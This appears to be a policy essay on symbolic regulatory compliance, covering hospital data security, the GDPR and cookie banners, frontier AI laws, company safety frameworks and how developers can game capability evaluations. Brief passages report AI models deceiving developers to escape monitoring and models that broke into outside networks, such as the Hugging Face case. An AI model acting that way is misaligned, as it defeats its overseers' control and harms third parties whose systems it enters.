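Johnson (2013) argues in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that early investment protects patients and lowers a hospital's total security costs. If so, competition is a poor explanation for why hospitals don't invest early, as it was for unsafe workplaces in California. Managers may underestimate the chance of a breach until their hospital has had one.

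### Symbolic security at hospitals under one federal rule

The federal Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to hospitals in every state. It is a management-based rule, requiring each hospital to protect patients' data but letting it decide which measures are reasonable. For instance, a hospital could forgo encryption if its own risk analysis did not justify it. This flexibility means a hospital can comply symbolically by installing a system that hardly anyone uses properly.

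In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tracked US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a sample that grew from 3,998 to 5,882, and found 938 breaches. They measured each hospital's investment by counting how many of about ten security technologies it had, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

No database records whether a hospital takes its security systems seriously, so Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the nine years. They labelled hospitals whose risk climbed steeply "symbolic adopters" and those whose risk levelled off after 2006 "substantive adopters".

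Hospitals in the symbolic group were more often old, small, for-profit or religious. They were also more likely to belong to small chains or have few advanced computer systems. Angst and colleagues had predicted most of this from theories about which organisations adopt practices for show. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be in the symbolic group, but those were more often in the substantive one.

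They had also expected that more security technology would mean fewer breaches. Across all hospitals, it was associated with more breaches. Within the symbolic group, the risk rose faster at hospitals with more technology. In the substantive group, technology had no significant effect on the trend, so even the hospitals that supposedly took security seriously got neither worse nor better.

The labels need caution because Angst and colleagues inferred symbolic adoption from breaches rather than observing it. Their model put hospitals with rising risk in one group, so that group's rising risk does not confirm the label. The independent evidence is that the groups contained different kinds of hospital, which has other explanations. A small, old hospital may have had the same intentions as a large one but fewer people to carry them out.

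The symbolic group must also have been small. By 2013 its estimated breach risk was 38 percentage points above the other group's, but only 2.1 percent of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model's average breach risk was close to the actual rate, the symbolic group included at most about one hospital in 18. The model may have identified a few hospitals with repeated breaches, and it doesn't show that symbolic compliance was common.

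Hospitals with more security technology might also report more breaches for reasons other than being less safe. Systems that detect intruders may reveal breaches that other hospitals never notice, and Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. They also suggest that publicity about new security may attract hackers. To test whether breaches were leading hospitals to buy technology, they compared investment in one year with breaches in later years, and the reverse. The results barely changed.

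The results also depend on how researchers count breaches. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues usually counted all its hospitals as breached, since most chains share a patient database, but Kwon and Johnson did not. As a result, Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with a breach from 2005 to 2010, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. This may partly explain why one study found that security spending helped and the other did not.

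The study by Angst and colleagues suggests that the number of security products a hospital owns is a poor measure of its safety, as the number of pollution controls was for factories in Gujarat. The study doesn't show that the federal rule caused symbolic compliance, because it has no comparison group of hospitals exempt from the rule.

### Less data in Europe after 2018

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies directly throughout the EU, whereas each country had to write the directive it replaced into its own law, with differing results. The GDPR covers more than 20 million firms, including foreign ones that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Firms must keep records of how they use personal data, assess risky uses in advance, report breaches promptly, and correct or delete data when people ask. Some must appoint a data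 protection officer. The regulation requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk but leaves each firm to decide what those are.

Over-compliance is hard to define when a law requires only "appropriate" measures. A firm that keeps backups for 60 days clearly exceeds a 30-day requirement, but a firm that spends more than its rivals on appropriate measures may be exceeding the standard or may only have received stricter legal advice. Surveys cited in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. These figures don't separate what the law required from what firms chose to add.

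Demirer and colleagues studied what firms did with their data, using a global cloud-computing company's monthly records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared firms that operated only within the EU with similar US firms in the same industry.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing power than expected from the trend among comparable US firms. Their storage could still have grown over that time: if a US firm's storage grew from 100 to 200 units, a 26 percent gap means that a similar EU firm's grew to about 148. The gap opened gradually over the two years, according to *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a summary by the NBER, the US economics research organisation that published the paper.

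Demirer and colleagues estimated the cost of the regulation by modelling how firms combine data and computing. They found that the two are strong complements, so a firm can't easily make up for having less data by doing more computing. They calculated that firms cut back as much as they would have if data had become 22 percent more expensive on average, and 28 percent more expensive for software firms.

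That increase raises a firm's total production costs very little, because storing data is a small part of them. The estimated rise is 0.08 percent for manufacturing and 0.62 percent for software. Across the industries studied, the added cost is estimated at €18.1 billion a year. The cost of data rose less for larger firms. This is common when uniform mandates have fixed compliance costs, and it gives large firms one more reason to support them.

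Storing less data probably makes people somewhat safer because it leaves less to steal. But Demirer and colleagues measured data in gigabytes, so a firm that halved its old website logs could look more careful than one that deleted a small file of medical histories. The GDPR also bars firms from holding more personal data than they need, so storing less may be compliance rather than extra effort. Demirer and colleagues did not try to measure the privacy benefits.

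The study also excludes multinational firms, which often hold the most data. It relies on one cloud provider, so EU firms might have moved data to other providers or to their own computers without the study detecting it. Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they left out firms that used several providers and when they looked only at start-ups, which tend to keep everything in the cloud. A wholesale move is therefore unlikely.

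### The same faulty banner on hundreds of sites

For most Europeans, the visible sign of the GDPR was the consent banner, which websites use to request permission to track visitors. The regulation set a stricter standard for consent. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored 6,579 popular websites across the 28 countries then in the EU, from before the regulation took effect until October 2018. By October, 62.1 percent showed a notice about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors, up 16 percentage points from January. About 85 percent had a privacy policy, and nearly three-quarters of the sites that already had one updated it around the compliance deadline.

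The GDPR was a success if measured by documents published. Degeling and colleagues also examined 28 common tools for showing consent notices. They concluded that the web had become more transparent but that people still lacked workable ways to accept or refuse tracking.

Many websites buy their consent banners from specialist suppliers. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) looked for banners from the five most popular suppliers on the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK, and found them on 680 sites. They checked these banners against three minimum legal conditions: the visitor must take a clear action to agree, refusing must be as easy as accepting, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three.

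Buying a ready-made banner is a cheap and reasonable way for a small shop to comply. The shop can't be expected to employ a privacy lawyer, and a good template would give it a better notice than it could write. But any mistake in a template is copied to every site that uses it. If each of the five suppliers had served an equal share of the 680 sites, one supplier's decision to tick a box in advance would have put the same defect on 136 of them, and the owners could all have believed in good faith that they had complied. Similar wording in AI companies' safety documents raises the same worry.

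Good faith doesn't explain every defect, because websites can usually change a template's settings and many earn money from tracking. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refuse button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A supplier that insisted on an easy refusal would therefore cost its customers advertising income, and they could switch to a more accommodating supplier, just as factories in Gujarat could choose their auditors. A site that offered an honest banner would lose income to competitors that did not, so website owners could reasonably say that they would improve their banners if everyone had to. The rules already applied to everyone, but most of the sites that Nouwens and colleagues checked still fell short.

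A few suppliers serve many sites, so a regulator could correct hundreds of cookie banners by getting one supplier to change its defaults. Regulators have tended to penalize individual sites instead. In September 2025, for example, the French data protection authority fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million for placing cookies without valid consent. A fine that large should concern the operators of other large sites, but those of small sites have much less to fear.

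In May 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 staff from the GDPR's requirement to keep records of how they process data, unless the processing is likely to be high-risk. In November it proposed broader changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would require sites to let visitors refuse cookies in one click and would eventually let people set their preference once, in their browser. That would take design decisions away from sites and their banner suppliers, and remove most of the gain from a confusing banner.

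The November package would also change the EU's rules on reporting breaches. Firms would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Firms would save effort on minor incidents, and regulators would have fewer reports to read. But the number of reported breaches would fall as soon as the change took effect, whether or not firms protected data any better, just as it rose in the US when states first required notices.

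## Laws for frontier AI developers and how the companies responded

Like the GDPR, the first laws for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) leave each firm to decide which precautions suit its risks. The leading companies were already doing much of what these laws require. California's legislators found in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that the major developers had voluntarily made it standard practice to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. They wanted a mandate because some developers reported too little or inconsistently.

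### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, counting later rounds of training. A company in this group with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. The law doesn't set the danger threshold or require a company to hold back a model that reaches it. SB 53 is therefore a management-based rule, like the accident rules for chemical plants. Unlike Massachusetts's toxics law, it requires firms to carry out their plans.

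Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

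Under the law, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice, but it gets no reward for doing so. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. SB 53 has also inspired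 a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2026. All providers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

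| | California | New York | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Heaviest duties** | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Above a revenue threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations, at any revenue |
| **Serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
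| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has to assess its systemic risks in Europe but has no duties under California's SB 53. In California, a start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report with each model, but not a framework. New York at first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to revenue, which reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

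The laws also differ in who sees the disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California requires companies to publish them, while the EU requires companies to report directly to regulators. Public reports give customers some chance to compare developers, so a company may benefit from being careful. Regulators can demand more detail, but customers don't see it.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that don't have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If Meta was right, the companies that signed agreed to do more than the law required, though they also got a simpler way to satisfy regulators.

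The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. The Act still applies to Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, just as SB 53 isn't limited to companies based in California. But a state attorney general can do little to enforce the law against a company with no staff or assets in the US, particularly if it publishes its models for anyone to download. Even a national mandate would not cover all the rivals of a US developer worried about Chinese competition.

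### California's proposal for a safety minimum

None of these laws sets how much a developer must spend on safety. On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which could do so. It would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which Becker did not name, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

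These labs would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power that labs use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Labs would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

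*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, lists minimum spending on safety and security among the bill's provisions. However, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could require a minimum share of computing power for risk reduction only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

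Requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risk would be the most direct test so far of whether they will devote resources to safety once their main rivals have to. It would also raise the question of what counts toward the minimum. A similar question troubled bank supervisors in 2011, when national authorities decided what counted as capital. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power, spends 6 on reducing risk and has to reach 10. It can move 4 units from other work, or it can relabel 4 units it already spends on something that serves both safety and its other work, such as training a model to write code with fewer security holes. A lab that already spends 14 could cut back to 10 and still comply.

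Another bill introduced that day, AB 1, would toughen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it would add outside evaluators who work inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. Both bills follow recommendations that the governor's office published in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, and that it have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

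Some staff at the leading companies publicly support the bills. Mowshowitz names Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back the bills. These are personal views and don't show what the companies will say when the legislature takes up the bills in January.

### What the companies ask for

In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, sent nearly seven weeks before he signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed the EU's code. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It said that large firms could absorb the cost but small ones often couldn't, and that Chinese companies would probably ignore state law and benefit from the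 delay to their US competitors.

In its letter, OpenAI asked more for fewer separate rules than for a rule that would bind its rivals. The level playing field it mentioned was for start-ups, which it wanted California to exempt from duplicative requirements. Its offer also required little change from OpenAI, which had already signed the EU's code and committed to working with CAISI.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has tied its precautions more closely to what its rivals do. It had previously committed not to train or release models beyond certain levels of ability until it had matching safeguards. When it loosened that policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that a company acting alone might not be able to achieve some of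 the strongest safeguards, such as security against theft by a foreign government.

Other companies had written similar conditions into their frameworks:

- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
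- **Google DeepMind.** The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.
- **Anthropic.** Its policy of October 2024 already allowed for lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

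These clauses are better evidence than a press statement because the companies wrote them before they needed them, in documents that critics would read closely. The clauses also work in the companies' favor, since each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If a binding standard applied to both a company and its rival, the company could no longer use the rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse on the precautions the standard covered.

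Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same pressure at the launch of SB 27. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Adler said companies largely skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". Adler was campaigning for the bill, but he no longer has a company's interests to protect.

### Whether one national rule would be a stronger one

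The opposing view is that companies ask for a single national rule to get rid of stricter state laws. OpenAI's letter gives this some support. In it, OpenAI proposed letting a voluntary agreement with a federal agency replace a binding state law, and a company can negotiate the terms of such an agreement or leave it.

California's legislators accepted only a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule, but the Office of Emergency Services must first find that rule at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that relies on the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law. This gives developers one reporting procedure without weakening the duty, so a company concerned mainly about duplication should have found it a reasonable model.

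A national rule can be strong. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power California doesn't have, and would override state AI laws. In principle, gaining that power in exchange for losing the state laws would be good for safety.

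If Congress cancels state laws before agreeing on a federal standard, companies may have no binding standard in the meantime. By December, White was describing Congress as seemingly unable to compromise, and Mowshowitz wrote that waiting for a federal bill was no longer credible. A company that wants one strict rule for everyone should be willing to keep the state laws until that rule takes effect, so its position on timing is better evidence of its motives than its support for a national standard is.

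### Why the companies can't simply agree

If only competition keeps developers from adopting costly safety practices, they could in theory sign a contract to spend more on safety or release models more slowly. US antitrust law makes that risky because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Two companies that agreed to delay their next models by six months would be withholding a better product from their customers.

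Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and that competitors could not override that choice by arguing that competition was unsafe.

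On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

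The subscribers may well lose, since they have to show that the companies made an agreement and not merely that their leaders held similar opinions. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because the companies' lawyers will have to defend every meeting and message on the subject, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses. The Justice Department's inquiry into the four carmakers that made a deal with California ended without action, but it had already shown other firms that a safety agreement could lead to a federal investigation.

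A statute avoids the antitrust problem because companies that each obey the same law haven't agreed on anything with each other. They may also lobby for the law together, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1961.

But the state has to make the decision itself. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a California scheme that required wine merchants to charge prices set by the producers, because the state enforced those prices without reviewing them. A law that told AI companies to agree on a release schedule among themselves could be struck down for the same reason. Under SB 27, a state office would set the limits and the waiting periods, so the labs would have nothing to negotiate with each other.

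### A rule for app makers alone can lower safety

Economists have begun to model how AI developers would respond to a minimum standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. The developer moves first and brings the product to safety level *s*₀. The specialist then raises it to *s*₁. Safer products sell better, so revenue equals *s*₁, and the two firms share it. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an even split, their profits are

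developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²

specialist: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until the next increment costs as much as the firm's half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, giving the product a safety level of 0.5. The table shows the results under two sets of minimum standards.

| | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
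| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded 0.38 before the rule. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.38 even if it starts from nothing. If the developer does no safety work, it loses some revenue but saves the full cost of that work, which leaves it slightly better off. The specialist then does all the work for a much smaller profit. Laufer and colleagues use a minimum of 0.49 in their own example, where the fall in safety is tiny. They prove that in this simple version of the model, some weak standard always makes the product less safe, as long as the firms share the revenue.

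In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety standards on both the developer and the specialist can double safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms can't reach this outcome voluntarily, because if the developer did 0.5 of safety work on its own, the specialist would still add only its usual 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. They therefore call regulation a "commitment device" and suggest this may explain why companies openly ask for it.

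In this case, firms sincerely want a mandate, but only because it would bind a business partner. The model doesn't include a rival developer, so it doesn't show that a mandate would calm a race between OpenAI and Google. Both firms do only what the two standards require, so the gain comes from a strict enough rule, not from firms becoming more willing to exceed it.

In the economic model, buyers reward every improvement in safety, and the regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall. These assumptions may be reasonable for a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, but they are a poor fit for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims aren't the customers. California, New York and the EU at least put their frontier duties on the developer, which avoids the arrangement that backfires.

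### A standard that is too strict can empty the market

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring result from different assumptions. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When accidents happen, the firms lose reputation or pay fines. The provider doesn't, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model. The provider and the firms can both invest in safety training, and each further investment prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

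Each firm has a total level of safety that it finds worth paying for, and it makes up whatever the provider leaves undone. Suppose that total is 10 and the provider supplies 4, so the firm adds 6. Here is what happens as the provider's minimum standard rises:

- **Minimum of 7.** The provider supplies 7 and the firm cuts its own effort to 3. Total safety stays at 10.
- **Minimum of 12.** The provider supplies 12 and the firm adds nothing. Total safety rises to 12.

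The standard of 7 crowds out half of the firm's own investment, so it would look successful to someone who counted only the provider's spending. But total safety never falls in this model. A minimum on the finished product doesn't reduce total safety either, and has no effect if it is below the level the firms would choose without it.

Profit limits how strict a standard can be. If meeting it costs more than the firms will pay, they may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market, which would end both the accidents and the benefits. Tsoy attributes the lack of backfiring to treating competition, bargaining and the cost of safety training in more detail than Laufer and colleagues do.

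Competition makes the firms in Tsoy's model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, whereas AI companies say competition pushes them to invest less. The firms do so because accidents cost them money and a firm with lower costs takes business from the others. Developers in a race have the opposite incentive if customers notice a late release but not an extra month of testing. Tsoy also finds, in the firms' dealings with their provider, a problem like the one AI companies describe. The firms would sometimes be willing, as a group, to pay the provider for more safety work, but they negotiate their fees separately, so the payment never happens.

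Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement, and includes only one provider in the main model. But SB 53 and the proposed SB 27 are meant to address catastrophic risks, and companies ask for uniform rules because there are several providers. Neither model therefore provides much evidence about whether frontier developers would exceed a standard that applied to all of them.

### What changed after the laws

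The record of what companies did is short. There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 covers every large US developer at once, and the developers outside its practical reach are mostly Chinese companies that differ in many other ways.

Most of the safety frameworks were published before SB 53 became law. Sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and about a dozen had done so by early 2025. SB 53 required large developers that had not joined in to do the same. The leading companies had little left to do, so most of what they spend on this part of the law is money they had already chosen to spend.

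In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it said could go beyond what regulators required. It loosened the voluntary document within two months of the law taking effect. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the two documents had been one, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

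Anthropic's reasons for that decision concerned its competitors' behaviour and the lack of stronger rules, so it would be wrong to blame the law. The decision is also consistent with the company's claim that it would do more if others had to, because SB 53 requires a rival to write a framework and follow it, but not to adopt the safeguards that Anthropic gave up.

The law may still push companies towards vaguer promises. A developer can now be penalised for breaking its own framework, so each specific commitment carries a legal risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over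 long periods. The dispute gives other companies good reason to word their frameworks more cautiously.

Incident reports are also hard to judge, because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. Most of its definitions involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without clearly meeting any of these definitions. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state's first annual anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

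Most of what the public knows comes from other channels. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor models that broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. As with breach notices, a higher count may only mean more disclosure, so it's impossible to tell from that number whether OpenAI became less careful.

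The Chinese developer Moonshot, which is outside these laws' practical reach, provides one of the clearer examples of a safety effort made without a mandate. In October 2026 it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot gave up some capability that customers who defend computer networks would have valued, while its competitors had no duty to do the same.

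The step made particular sense for Moonshot because it planned to let anyone download the model, which it did in November. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse suspicious requests or close an account, but Moonshot can do neither once a user has a copy. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 percent on the same test. Anyone who downloads the new model can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

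## How AI evaluation rules can be copied or gamed

The hacking test on which Moonshot's model fell from 90.5 to 81 percent is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Laws for frontier developers depend heavily on such tests. SB 53, for instance, lets the developer choose the test and the pass mark, much like a bank that estimates the risk of its own loans.

### Five decisions behind one score

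A developer that wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network without human help must first choose a test. Puzzles from student hacking contests are cheap to run and easy to grade. A mock network that would take a skilled person two days to break into is closer to the real danger but costs far more to build. A model that solves most of the puzzles may make no progress on the network.

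The developer also decides which version of the model to test. The version it plans to release has usually been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it may decline the tasks and score close to zero. That low score is reassuring about misuse by ordinary users, but someone who stole the model could train the refusals away.

The score also depends on how hard testers try to bring out the model's abilities, which they call elicitation. They can write better instructions, give the model hacking tools, or allow it more time or more attempts. Suppose the model solves a typical task in one attempt out of ten. It scores 10 percent with one attempt per task, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, with ten attempts if any success counts. A real attacker can usually retry, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

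In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. OpenAI had used an earlier version with more computing power, and the two runs covered different sets of problems, so both figures could be right.

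OpenAI had a commercial reason to show o3 at its best. When a test measures a dangerous skill, the incentive is reversed, because a low score spares the developer the cost of extra safeguards. A developer can get a lower score without falsifying anything by allowing the model only one attempt per task.

The developer then sets the threshold for danger. If that is 50 percent, the hacking model counts as safe when it gets one attempt per task and dangerous when it gets ten. Finally, the developer decides whether to publish the score and the method, or only a statement that the model stayed below the threshold.

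### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the public version, the company said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

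The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

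METR's own estimate of the speed-up shows how much the method matters. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale, and compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
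|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Statistical margin of error on that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An honest analyst could therefore have put Anthropic on either side of a threshold of 2. Other evidence diverged even further. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence on a different question.

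### Frameworks with the same headings

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, surveys a dozen company frameworks for frontier AI, which have much the same parts. Companies typically describe which abilities would count as dangerous, how they will protect the model from theft, what safeguards they will add before release, and when they would stop.

Companies' AI safety policies resemble each other partly because they follow a common template. METR described the basic components of such a policy in September 2023, days after Anthropic published the first one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 then agreed on a list of topics to cover, and SB 53 now prescribes ten subjects. Shared headings are therefore no longer evidence that companies think alike.

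The thresholds are similar in subject but not in wording. The versions that three companies published in 2025 set these for biological and chemical weapons:

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | How much help would count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help, beyond what they could do without the model, in creating a known threat |
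| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Enough to increase substantially their ability to cause mass casualties |

None of these thresholds contains a number. Two companies could give the same model to the same volunteers, see the same improvement, and disagree about whether it was "significant" or "meaningful". Meta's February 2025 framework differed by reserving its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall short of that level if another tool would enable the same attack.

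There is a reasonable case for this kind of copying. Helping amateurs make weapons is such an obvious danger that competent teams working separately would probably all have listed it. Shared categories make it easier to compare companies, and a small developer can borrow a structure it couldn't have designed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practices from the other frameworks could have scored 52 percent, which suggests that the companies have copied too little from each other.

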